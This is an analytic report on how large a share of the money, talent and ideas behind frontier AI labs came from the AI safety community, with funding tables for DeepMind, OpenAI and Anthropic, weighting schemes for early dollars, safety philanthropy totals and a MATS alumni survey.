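# The AI safety community's share of the money, talent and ideas behind AI progress

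## Who counts as the safety community, and what counts as an input

The AI safety community is a loose network of researchers, donors, writers and company founders who work on artificial intelligence because they fear that advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Some of its members also founded, funded or staffed the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Both sides of the debate agree that people who feared advanced AI helped build it, but they disagree about whether those people supplied a large or small part of what went into AI progress.

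*What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), by Richard Ngo, makes one of the fullest recent cases that the safety community played a large part in AI progress. Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that researchers who set out to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want, played a major role in advancing capabilities at all three labs. In this debate, capabilities work is work that makes AI systems more able, whatever its stated purpose. His main evidence is that, in lab after lab, alignment researchers first scaled up large language models, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, and then added reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Ngo writes partly from memory, as a disillusioned insider, and after publication he withdrew a claim about one researcher's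 conduct. He complains that the community did the opposite of what it had planned, but he declines to say that the acceleration was bad for the world.

Outsiders have made the same charge. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accused the people who warn of extinction of "doing their best to accelerate it". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the charge most bluntly in a February 2023 tweet, reprinted in the newsletter Smoking Robot (2023). He wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known writer on AI extinction risk, had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people across most intellectual work.) He credited Yudkowsky with interesting many people in AGI, helping DeepMind to find funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic, which is a reason to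 discount "than anyone else", but he had first-hand knowledge of OpenAI's founding.

The objections come mostly from within the community. Under Ngo's companion post, *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, one commenter proposed that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while AI systems were weak, so perhaps no available strategy would have produced a much better ratio. Another asked what the ratio would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, suggests that safety-minded people may have been too few to win the fights that mattered, for example if winning a dispute inside a lab takes half of the staff and they make up 5%. These objections concern blame and power. They don't settle how much the community supplied, because a group can provide a good deal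 of a company's early money and talent and still control very little of what the company does.

Some people hold a middle position. A passage in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* credits alignment ideas and the surrounding communities with a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of the three labs, and its writer says they are quite uncertain whether the world would be better without them. "Major", "pretty substantial" and "more than anyone else" are hard to compare. Turning them into numbers requires deciding who belongs to the community, what they contributed, and what total to measure it against.

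### Concern about AI risk, and the three labs

Worry about superintelligent AI is older than the AI labs. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good raised the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that could improve themselves might quickly become much smarter than people. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave the idea a wider audience in 1983. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes Yudkowsky as one of the first to take superintelligent AI seriously. By 2008 he was arguing that the future might depend mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross some threshold of intelligence.

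By 2011 the concern had reached people with money. At a conference in Copenhagen that August, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype, told the audience he was worried that AIs superior to humans would wipe us out. He said he had no doubt that people would create such AIs in the near future. The physics blog Backreaction reported the talk with friendly bemusement in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011), and the blogger admitted to knowing little about the topic. Mainstream attention came later, in January 2015, when Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and dozens of AI experts signed an open letter calling for research on how to avoid the technology's pitfalls.

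DeepMind opened in London in November 2010. Shane Legg, one of its three founders, had already given talks on the dangers of AGI, and in 2011 he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century". OpenAI was founded in December 2015, with Musk among its founders, and Altman has said that Yudkowsky's arguments were critical to the decision to start it. Anthropic was founded in 2021, when Dario Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI to build a lab whose declared purpose was safety.

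### Three rules for membership

A motive, a paymaster and a social circle can each serve as the test of membership, and they pick out different people.

Under the *motive rule*, a person counts if they give the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI as a reason for the work in question. This rule comes closest to what the dispute is about, and dated public statements often show whether someone meets it. But such statements are easy to make and can make the speaker look good. Ngo no longer treats them as authoritative. He recalls Altman arguing that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by using up slack in the supply of computing power before it could cause a sudden jump. Ngo stopped believing that this was Altman's real reason when he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the supply.

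Under the *funding rule*, work counts if safety-motivated donors or investors paid for it. This is the easiest rule to apply because grants and investment rounds leave records. But it depends on the motive rule, since someone must first decide which funders are safety-motivated. It also includes engineers who have never thought about extinction if a safety-motivated donor paid their salaries, and it leaves out researchers who worry about extinction but are paid by Google.

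Under the *affiliation rule*, a person counts if they take part in the community's social circles. These include LessWrong, the web forum that Yudkowsky started, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. Ngo thinks the term "AI safety" is now mainly useful for describing a social cluster, which supports this rule as a description. Ideas and recruits did travel through these circles. But nobody keeps a membership list, and people drift in and out.

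Five people show how far the answers diverge.

Musk signed the 2015 letter and co-founded OpenAI, so the motive rule covers that part of his career. It much less clearly covers xAI, the rival lab he founded in 2023. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* uses him as the example of someone who picked up the worry without fully understanding it. He spoke about AI at an effective altruism conference in 2015 but never participated much in the movement.

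Amodei discussed AI risk with Yudkowsky in 2014 and was lead author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that helped move the field towards practical experiments. He then pushed OpenAI to scale up its language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to Ngo, a significant part of his justification was that alignment research needed stronger models. The motive rule therefore covers even his capabilities work, if one believes that justification. Safety-motivated investors, including Tallinn, backed Anthropic at the start, but corporations later invested much more.

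Legg counts under the motive rule because of statements he made long before such views were fashionable, and Ngo describes him as an early LessWrong participant. The result under the funding rule is mixed, because Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, but Google bought the company in 2014 and funded it from then on.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, is the hardest person to classify. He co-wrote *Concrete Problems* but mostly worked on reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward, where he developed an algorithm called PPO. Ngo remembers him presenting WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest. Whether PPO counts as a contribution from the safety community affects any tally of ideas, since OpenAI later used it for RLHF.

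Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation has funded a large part of the safety field and made an early grant to OpenAI.

| Person | Motive rule | Funding rule | Affiliation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Yes for OpenAI, doubtful for xAI | Only as an early donor to OpenAI | No |
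| Dario Amodei | Yes | Partly at OpenAI; yes for Anthropic's first years | Yes |
| Shane Legg | Yes | Partly until 2014, then no | Yes, early on |
| John Schulman | For some projects | Partly, in OpenAI's first years | Weak |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Yes, for his AI giving | Yes, as the funder | Yes |

Moskovitz is the easiest person in the table to classify, and the only one who contributed just money. How to classify the researchers depends on the project and the year, so it makes more sense to classify pieces of work than to give each person a permanent label.

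That suggests two readings. The narrow reading counts only work for which the person or funder gave catastrophic risk as a main reason at the time. The broad reading counts all the AI work of anyone who passed any of the three rules during the period. PPO falls outside the narrow reading and probably inside the broad one. The broad reading also includes xAI, because of Musk's early worries. Few people on either side would accept that, so the broad reading works better as an upper limit than as a best guess. Giving an estimate for only one reading hides how much the result depends on the definition.

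### Inputs and shares

The inputs to AI progress are usually divided into money, talent and ideas. Money includes the computing power it buys. Talent is the working time of researchers, engineers and the people who found and run the labs. Ideas are the techniques in use and the broader convictions that guide a lab's research, such as the belief that language models would keep improving as they grew.

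An idea counts as an input only once somebody shares it, so a measure of the community's contribution will miss ideas that its members held back. Ngo gives the example of Janus, a pseudonymous researcher who knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers) more than a year before it became common. As Ngo understands it, she did not publicise it widely, for fear of speeding up capabilities. Others introduced the technique anyway.

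An input share is then a simple fraction:

share = (amount of the input that the safety community supplied in a period) ÷ (amount that everyone supplied in the same period)

The numerator depends on the membership rule. The other two choices, the denominator and the period, can move the answer just as far.

The safety community's share of funding depends partly on the period measured. In an invented example, a new lab raises $100 million, including $60 million from safety-motivated investors. Five years later it raises $10 billion, including another $60 million from the same investors. Their share was 60% at the start and is about 1.2% over the whole period, although they gave the same amount each time. Both figures are correct, but the 60% matters more if early money decided whether the lab would exist, and the 1.2% matters more if the question is who paid for the systems now in use. DeepMind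 was funded in a similar order, by a small group of early backers and then by Google.

Much of the disagreement about the community's share comes from the choice of denominator. The total might cover all machine learning, only the frontier labs, or only the people deliberately aiming at AGI, who were rare in the 2010s. Safety-motivated researchers may have done a fairly small fraction of all capabilities work but a much larger fraction of the work aimed at AGI, so people who cite very different fractions can agree on all the facts. The share also depends on whether helping to found a lab counts as capabilities work. A count of papers would leave this out, but including it raises the community's share for the past decade considerably, because the community's influence was most concentrated in founding labs.

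### Safety's slice of AI and the community's part in AI progress

Arguments about the safety community often confuse the share of AI spending or staff that goes to safety work with the share of the inputs to AI progress that came from the safety community.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from when OpenAI had about 400 employees, estimated that there were roughly 300 full-time technical safety researchers and perhaps 100,000 or more people in machine learning, a ratio of 0.3%. It counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, a little under 2% of the company. These were rough guesses meant to show how neglected alignment was, and the field has grown a great deal since.

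Counts of safety work cannot show that the community contributed little to AI progress, because they sort people by task, and the community's contribution depends on who did the work, whatever the work was. Three alignment-motivated researchers whom Ngo names, Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders, worked on WebGPT, which he regards as the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. A strict count of safety work might leave them out, but their work is part of the community's contribution. Such counts can also include work that falls outside it. Early users of products built on GPT-2 got the model to write pornography, and OpenAI staff worked on ways to block it. A company can record that as safety spending, but it counts toward the community's contribution to AI progress only if community members did the work and it made the models more capable.

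Work on RLHF counts as both safety and capabilities research. Alignment researchers at OpenAI developed it as a step towards supervising stronger systems, but it also turned raw language models into products that people wanted to use. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, said of the company's early chatbot, Sparrow, that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". A lab that spent more on RLHF would have increased both the safety share of its budget and the safety community's contribution to making AI more capable.

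## Safety-motivated money in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

Money is better documented than talent or ideas. Charities file tax returns, companies announce their funding rounds, and Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made years of private payments public in court. These records provide a short, dated list of times when people worried about catastrophic risk funded a frontier lab.

| Date | Lab | Safety-linked funder | Amount | What the funder received |
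|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | DeepMind | Jaan Tallinn's investment fund | Not public | About 1% of the company; Tallinn was also a director |
| 2016–2020 | OpenAI | Elon Musk | About $38 million | Co-chair until February 2018; no equity |
| 2017–2020 | OpenAI | Open Philanthropy | $30 million | A board seat; no equity |
| 2018 | OpenAI | Tallinn; Sam Bankman-Fried's firm Alameda Research | Not public | No equity |
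| 2021 | Anthropic | Tallinn (lead), Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research | $124 million for the whole round | Equity |
| 2022 | Anthropic | Bankman-Fried (lead), Tallinn, the Center for Emerging Risk Research | $580 million for the whole round | Equity |
| 2026 | Anthropic | Situational Awareness LP | Not public, within a $65 billion round | Equity |

The Anthropic amounts include money from investors with no known tie to the safety community, so they are upper limits on safety-motivated money. Musk belongs in the table only if his early worries about AI are enough to count his money as safety-motivated.

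### DeepMind

Tallinn took up AI safety after a four-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. He later invested in DeepMind and joined its board. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's short biography, *Jaan Tallinn*, lists both roles.

Some accounts have overstated Jaan Tallinn's role in funding DeepMind. In an online exchange, *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, Tallinn objected to the sentence that gives the exchange its title. He wrote that he had not taken part in DeepMind's first round, and that his fund joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. The writer he corrected agreed that the sentence made the two men look like the main funders from the start, and edited it.

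Tallinn did not say how many dollars he invested, and his 1% stake is a poor guide to the amount because a start-up's share price usually changes from round to round. As a director, he also had more say than 1% of the votes would have given him. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, his money became a negligible part of the company's total spending. By 2023 DeepMind's expenses were roughly $1 billion a year.

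### OpenAI's donations

OpenAI depended on donations until it set up a for-profit arm in March 2019. Its founders had announced $1 billion in commitments at the launch in December 2015, a figure that Musk suggested, according to OpenAI (2024). Most of that money never arrived, and TechStory's *Elon Musk's OpenAI Funding Controversy* reports, based on tax filings, that the nonprofit received $133.2 million from its founding through 2021. Most of this came before the for-profit arm existed, and only $3,066 came in 2021. OpenAI's own figures are similar, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

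Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna fund, gave $30 million of this. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Under the terms, Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and share oversight of its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and relatively little from the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk.

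The write-up also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then OpenAI researchers, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. By 2021 the Amodei siblings were running Anthropic, so the OpenAI and Anthropic entries in the table are hardly independent. According to Semafor, Tallinn had met Dario Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation.

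People disagreed at the time about whether $30 million was a lot. Open Philanthropy wrote that it was often hesitant to provide too high a proportion of any organisation's funding, but was comfortable with the proportion here. The blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the sum meant little to OpenAI, then what OpenAI gained was an endorsement as a safety project. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. The grant was 3% of the announced $1 billion, which makes "endorsement" a reasonable reading, but it was 23% of the $133.2 million that donors actually gave.

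Musk gave more. The best record is a federal court order that followed a hearing in January 2026, FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Its summary of undisputed facts puts his donations at approximately $38 million, including quarterly gifts of $5 million in 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for OpenAI's office rent between September 2016 and September 2020. Larger figures have circulated, and TechStory's article describes how a claim of $100 million shrank to $50 million. Musk supplied 29% of the donations by the court's figure, and at most about a third by OpenAI's own account.

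Open Philanthropy and Musk together gave $68 million, or 51% of the donations. The safety-motivated share of OpenAI's charitable income was therefore about a quarter without Musk and about half with him. Even the higher figure is incomplete, because OpenAI (2018) named Tallinn and Jed McCaleb among its new donors that February without giving amounts. Large gifts also came from outside the community. According to PC Gamer's *Gabe Newell was an enthusiastic supporter of OpenAI in 2018*, Newell, who runs the games company Valve, gave $20 million that year. His gift was 15% of the nonprofit's total.

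Tax filings can mislead about who funded OpenAI and how much they gave. Musk paid partly through YC.org, which acted as OpenAI's sponsor until OpenAI won charitable status, and then through accounts at Vanguard and Fidelity that pass gifts on to charities. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running account of the trial, lists OpenAI's major donors for 2018. They include Fidelity Charitable, whose gift may well be Musk's money, as well as Alameda Research, Amazon's cloud business and Good Ventures. Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, so its entry is most likely an instalment of the same $30 million. Cash totals also leave out gifts in kind, such as the discounted computing power Microsoft supplied to OpenAI in 2016 in return for being named as a sponsor.

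OpenAI may not have needed Open Philanthropy's money much when it accepted the grant, but may have needed it a good deal a year later. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* recalled that Altman had been relaxed about the grant, along the lines of "no worries if not". The September after the grant, Musk told his co-founders he would stop funding them. Altman later testified that OpenAI was then running "on a shoestring" and that in 2018 it raised a little under $50 million against a goal of $100 million. Open Philanthropy kept paying $10 million a year during this time, and if one instalment fell in 2018, it made up about a fifth of OpenAI's income that year.

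### From donations to billions

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in the for-profit arm, about seven and a half times everything donors ever gave the nonprofit. It added $2 billion in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. Courthouse News' *Altman testifies Musk wanted control of OpenAI* reports that total investment in the for-profit had reached about $175 billion by the time of the trial in 2026, including the value of the intellectual property the nonprofit had transferred.

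The last row of the table below uses a wider total, the $725 billion that four companies plan to spend on capital projects in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of it pays for data centres and chips, not all of which are for AI, and it covers only one year.

| Total used as the denominator | Amount | Open Philanthropy ($30 million) | With Musk ($68 million) |
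|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments announced in 2015 | $1 billion | 3% | 6.8% |
| Donations received through 2021 | $133 million | 23% | 51% |
| Donations plus Microsoft's 2019 investment | $1.13 billion | 2.6% | 6% |
| The same plus Microsoft's 2021 investment | $3.13 billion | 1% | 2.2% |
| The same plus Microsoft's 2023 investment | $13.1 billion | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| All investment in OpenAI's for-profit, 2026 | About $175 billion | 0.02% | 0.04% |
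| Four technology companies' planned spending, 2026 | About $725 billion | 0.004% | 0.009% |

The rows that add Microsoft's money leave out OpenAI's other early investors, so the true percentages in those rows are somewhat lower. The $30 million's share falls by a factor of more than 5,000 between the second row and the last.

One argument for the low estimates is that OpenAI's founders believed in 2017 that building AGI would take more capital than donations could provide. Altman testified that Musk gave OpenAI "a zero percent chance of success" without massive investment. On this account, donors funded only the early stage of OpenAI's work.

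One argument for the larger estimates is that donations had already built something valuable by the time investors arrived. After OpenAI opened its for-profit arm, it moved all its employees there, along with "substantially all" of the intellectual property the nonprofit had developed. In a March 2018 email, before Microsoft invested, its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether the big donors knew that the machine learning talent they had paid to gather might become the basis for a closed commercial venture. The email is good evidence that a future investor thought the donated money had built something valuable. It is weaker evidence of how much of that value to credit to the donors, since someone else's money might have gathered the same talent. The later discussion of counterfactuals takes up that question.

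### Anthropic's first two rounds

In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in its Series A, a start-up's first large investment round. Tallinn led the round. The other named investors were Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, Eric Schmidt and James McClave. It is hard to say whether Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, counts as a safety-motivated investor, because his science foundation has paid for work on both AI safety and faster AI progress.

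In 2022, Anthropic raised $580 million in its Series B from a group led by Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a major funder of effective altruist causes. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research.

Compared with OpenAI's early donations, these rounds came almost entirely from the community's own circles. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor put in, so the community's exact contribution is unknown. It is at most $704 million, the total of the two rounds. It is unlikely to be small, because a lead investor normally supplies a large part of a round.

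The money also went directly into AI development. Anthropic said it would spend the Series A on "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems". When it announced the Series B, it had around 40 employees. The round raised about $14 million per employee, far more than salaries could absorb, so most of it must have been meant for computing power. The stated purpose was to study safety in large models, which required the company to build them first.

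| Total used as the denominator | Amount | Highest possible safety-motivated share |
|---|---|---|
| Series A and B | $704 million | 100% |
| All venture funding by 2023 | About $1.5 billion | 47% |
| Series A, B and H only | $65.7 billion | 1.1% |
| Four technology companies' planned spending, 2026 | About $725 billion | 0.1% |

The third row uses Anthropic's Series H, announced in May 2026, which raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). That was 92 times the size of the first two rounds combined. The row leaves out the rounds in between, so the community's share of all the money raised to date is below 1.1%, unless safety-motivated investors also supplied much of the later rounds. The firms that led the Series H (Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia) are ordinary technology investors.

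### What each dollar counts for

Every percentage so far treats a dollar as a dollar. Other treatments are possible, and they can all be written as one formula:

weighted share = (sum of w × d over safety-motivated dollars) ÷ (sum of w × d over all dollars)

Here d is an amount of money and w is the weight it receives. The arguments are about w.

**Equal weight** sets w to 1 for every dollar. This is appealing because it requires no judgement about which dollars mattered. But it assumes that a dollar of Musk's money spent on office rent in 2017 did as much for AI progress as a dollar spent on chips in 2026. It also shrinks an early funder's share as a lab grows, as it did for the invented lab in the previous section. If OpenAI had folded in 2019, Open Philanthropy's share would have stayed at 23%, so the grant would look more important even though it had achieved less.

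**Share of the round** gives each round the same total weight, whatever its size. If Anthropic's first two rounds were entirely safety-motivated and its six later lettered rounds had no safety money, the average safety-motivated share over the eight rounds would be 25%, against about 1% of the dollars. This makes sense if the company needed every round to survive, so that failing to raise $124 million in 2021 would have ended the project just as failing to raise $65 billion in 2026 would. It makes less sense once a company has plenty of willing investors, as Anthropic does now. The result also depends on how a company divides its fundraising into rounds, since splitting one large round into two would lower every earlier investor's share.

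**Share of ownership** credits investors with the stake they received at the price agreed at the time. Investors who put $65 billion into Anthropic in 2026 received about 6.7% of the company (65 ÷ 965), leaving 93.3% with existing shareholders. If investors from the first two rounds still held 10% between them (an invented figure), their shares would have been worth about $96 billion, although they had supplied around 1% of the money. This measure gives credit for taking risk early, which seems right. But it assumes that investors priced the company sensibly and that a stake reflects what its holder contributed to the company, when it may mostly reflect how well they bargained.

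Measured by ownership, Open Philanthropy and Musk each have a 0% share of OpenAI, because they were donors and received no shares. In 2017 the founders discussed a for-profit subsidiary in which Musk would have held a majority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. The plan came to nothing, and in March 2019 Musk asked Altman to state publicly that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. Under this measure, the same money could have counted for more than half of the company or none of it, depending on a negotiation.

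One way to estimate the donors' share of OpenAI is to divide the nonprofit's stake in proportion to their donations. The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit is now called, owns 26% of the business, so this method gives Open Philanthropy about 6% of OpenAI, or about 13% with Musk included. But the 26% stake came out of a restructuring in 2025, long after most of the donors had finished giving, and they have no claim to any of it. Board votes are another possible measure. After Musk left the board in February 2018, Karnofsky was one of four directors, so Open Philanthropy, which had given 23% of the donations, had a representative with a quarter of the votes.

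**Weight by date** multiplies each dollar by a factor that is larger for earlier spending. The factor is hard to choose, and the result depends heavily on it. If a dollar counts twice as much for each year earlier, Open Philanthropy's $30 million from 2017 is equivalent to about $15 billion in 2026, or 2% of what the four technology companies planned to spend that year. If it counts three times as much, the grant is equivalent to about $590 billion, or 81%. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?*, a forum discussion of the labs' early funders, cites growth in training compute of about 4.2 times a year. Used as the factor, that rate would make the grant worth 17 times the four companies' planned spending, which is implausible.

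Early dollars are probably worth more than late ones, but no one has found a way to measure how much more. The growth rate of compute shows how fast the industry expanded, but it is little help in estimating how much an early dollar contributed to that expansion.

Musk's lawyers put a value on his early support for OpenAI when they sought up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft. *Elon Musk seeking up to $134 billion from OpenAI, Microsoft* (Burke, 2026) reports that the claim rested on calculations by a financial economist, C. Paul Wazzan. The $134 billion is about $3,500 for every dollar of the $38 million Musk donated, while OpenAI's valuation of over $800 billion on $175 billion of investment comes to less than $5 for the average dollar. The $3,500 is not a reliable measure of what early money was worth, because Musk also lent the project his name and time, and because a plaintiff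 has every reason to aim high. The court never tested the figure, because in May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's case after two hours on the grounds that he had sued too late, and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

None of the four weights is neutral, and they suit different questions. Equal weight is suited to measuring who paid for the industry as it now stands. Share of the round comes closer to measuring who got a particular company started, and it is the better guide for Anthropic in 2021. For OpenAI, the share of donations before the Microsoft deal seems the most informative single figure, because those donations paid for the team and the research that Microsoft then invested in.

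### Safety philanthropy

The safety philanthropy totals below cover grants to nonprofits, academics and independent researchers who work on reducing AI risk. They are rough estimates based on funders' published grant lists and announcements.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
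| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mainly Tallinn) | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Smaller funds | About $20 million | About $30 million |
| **Total** | **About $550 million** | **About $1.8 billion** |

These are loose estimates. Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure covers only the grants it published. Longview mostly advises other donors, so some money may be counted twice. Longview's 2026 figure is double what it moved in the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion, spread over all its causes, will go to AI. Even so, spending has clearly grown. The whole field spent about $9 million in 2017 by one estimate, and effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019 by another.

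The 2017 estimate of safety spending cannot include a full year's instalment of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, because that instalment was $10 million, more than the estimate for the entire field. Yet Open Philanthropy made the grant as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Nearly all the money went to an organisation whose main activity, by the foundation's own description, was advancing the state of the art. The same payment can therefore be counted as safety philanthropy, as a contribution to AI progress, or as both. Counting it as safety spending would have more than doubled the field's total that year.

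The $1.8 billion is about 0.25% of the $725 billion in planned technology spending. That is safety's share of AI spending, and it is a poor measure of who built AI. Most of the grants in the $1.8 billion did not fund work on frontier models. The total also excludes the two Anthropic rounds and Tallinn's DeepMind shares, because they were investments, as well as Musk's rent payments.

Some of the philanthropy contributed indirectly, by paying for courses, fellowships and doctorates for people who later joined the labs. Their work counts as talent, so also counting their training costs as money would credit the community twice, unless money and talent are totalled separately.

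### Money flowing back

Early backers' shares in AI companies have started to fund safety work. The clearest case is the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which invested in Anthropic's first two funding rounds. It now operates as Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit that invests for profit and makes grants on AI misuse, cooperation between AI systems and AI welfare. Macroscopic gave about $30 million for AI safety in 2025 and plans to give $100 million in 2026. The rise in Anthropic's value is the most likely explanation for the increase, though Macroscopic has other investments.

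Tallinn has also funded both AI development and efforts to restrain it. He led Anthropic's Series A, and he is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose priorities include speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres and off-switches. Semafor, in the headline of its profile, described him as an investor who "thinks he failed". It is hard to say whether his money has sped up or slowed AI overall, because even if he spends his gains on campaigns to slow the industry, he has still funded part of it, and the campaigns may or may not work.

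The sums at OpenAI are larger and the link to safety is weaker. *Built to benefit everyone*, by the company's chair, Bret Taylor, valued the Foundation's equity in October 2025 at about $130 billion, nearly a thousand times the total donations the nonprofit had ever received. By the trial in 2026 the Foundation's assets had reached $200 billion. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* points out that little of the 26% stake is cash it can give away. The Foundation's first large set of grants went to 208 community nonprofits for things like job training, veterans' mental health and AI literacy. The grants total $40.5 million (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*, 2025), or 0.03% of the stake.

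The Foundation has since set up a programme on "AI resilience" under Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. The programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. If the Foundation spends $250 million on it in 2026, it will be one of the three largest funders in the table. It is doubtful that this money should count as the safety community's, because a company's own foundation controls the grants and only part of the programme concerns catastrophic risk from AI itself.

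Returns of this kind do not reduce the community's share of the inputs. When an early investor sells shares to someone else, the company does not return the original investment, which it has usually spent long ago. The sale changes who owns the company but not who funded it. In the most extreme case, FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 ended any safety-motivated control of Bankman-Fried's investments, but Anthropic had already received its $580 million.

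In an interview quoted in the forum discussion of the labs' early funders, Karnofsky defended the OpenAI grant by explaining that the arrangement included a board seat, which would let Open Philanthropy help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. Another participant in the board-seat thread said that clear evidence of one director's influence is very hard to establish. Because the grant's effect on safety is much harder to see than the $30 million itself, any financial account will show the community's contribution to AI progress more clearly than its contribution to safety.

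### Funds that invest in AI infrastructure

The newest money linked to the safety community comes from investment funds and is much less like charity. The best-known fund is Situational Awareness LP, which Leopold Aschenbrenner started after leaving OpenAI, where he had worked on the team for aligning superhuman systems. Anthropic named it among the significant investors in its Series H but did not say how much the fund invested.

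In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo uses the same fund as an example of safety people seeking out the investments that speed up AI the most. He writes that Situational Awareness had just put $400 million into easing a key bottleneck in chip production. That is 0.06% of the four companies' planned spending for 2026, but more than three times Anthropic's Series A and about as much as Coefficient Giving's published AI safety grants for all of 2025. The percentage could understate the investment's effect. If a single component limits how many chips the industry can make, relieving the shortage allows other people's money to be spent as well.

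Ngo's wider point is about an argument he had heard from Altman and others, that faster progress on algorithms would make AI safer by using up spare computing power. The argument fails if the same circles then invest in increasing the supply of computing power. This criticism applies to the community as a whole, but the people who made the argument may never have agreed with those who invest in chip suppliers.

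It is also unclear whose money this is. A fund manager invests mostly clients' money, and the clients may only want a return. The funding rule would exclude a fund full of ordinary investors, however worried its manager is about AI safety. The narrow reading depends on Aschenbrenner's own reasons for investing. The broad reading requires only his earlier work on alignment, so it would include the $400 million chip investment, which alone is nearly six times what Musk and Open Philanthropy together gave to OpenAI.

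## Career surveys and staff counts

Much safety philanthropy pays for people. One team at Coefficient Giving gave more than $150 million in 2025 for capacity building (recruiting and training people to work on catastrophic risks), according to *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a post by one of the team's grantmakers. A reader replied that such programmes also lead people into capabilities work, but said they did not know how large the effect was.

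Alumni surveys, public career profiles and rough headcounts provide the evidence on how much of the labs' talent the safety community supplies, and on whether the training programmes add more to safety than to capabilities.

### The MATS alumni survey

MATS, which began in late 2021, is the largest training programme for AI safety researchers. It now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. For its *Alumni Impact Analysis*, MATS surveyed alumni and received 72 responses, a response rate of 46%. Of these respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or AI control (ways to stop a system from doing harm even if it cannot be trusted). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities.

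Defenders of the programmes have relied on these numbers. One commenter on the Coefficient Giving post excluded the independent researchers and concluded that MATS sent about three people into capabilities work for every 100 it sent into safety work.

But 1.4% of 72 is one person, so a second such answer would have doubled the figure. The response rate implies that MATS had about 157 alumni at the time, about 85 of whom did not answer. If nine of the 157, or 6%, had been in capabilities, a random sample of 72 would have included no more than one of them only about 3% of the time. If the people who answered were a random sample, the true figure is therefore unlikely to be much above 6%.

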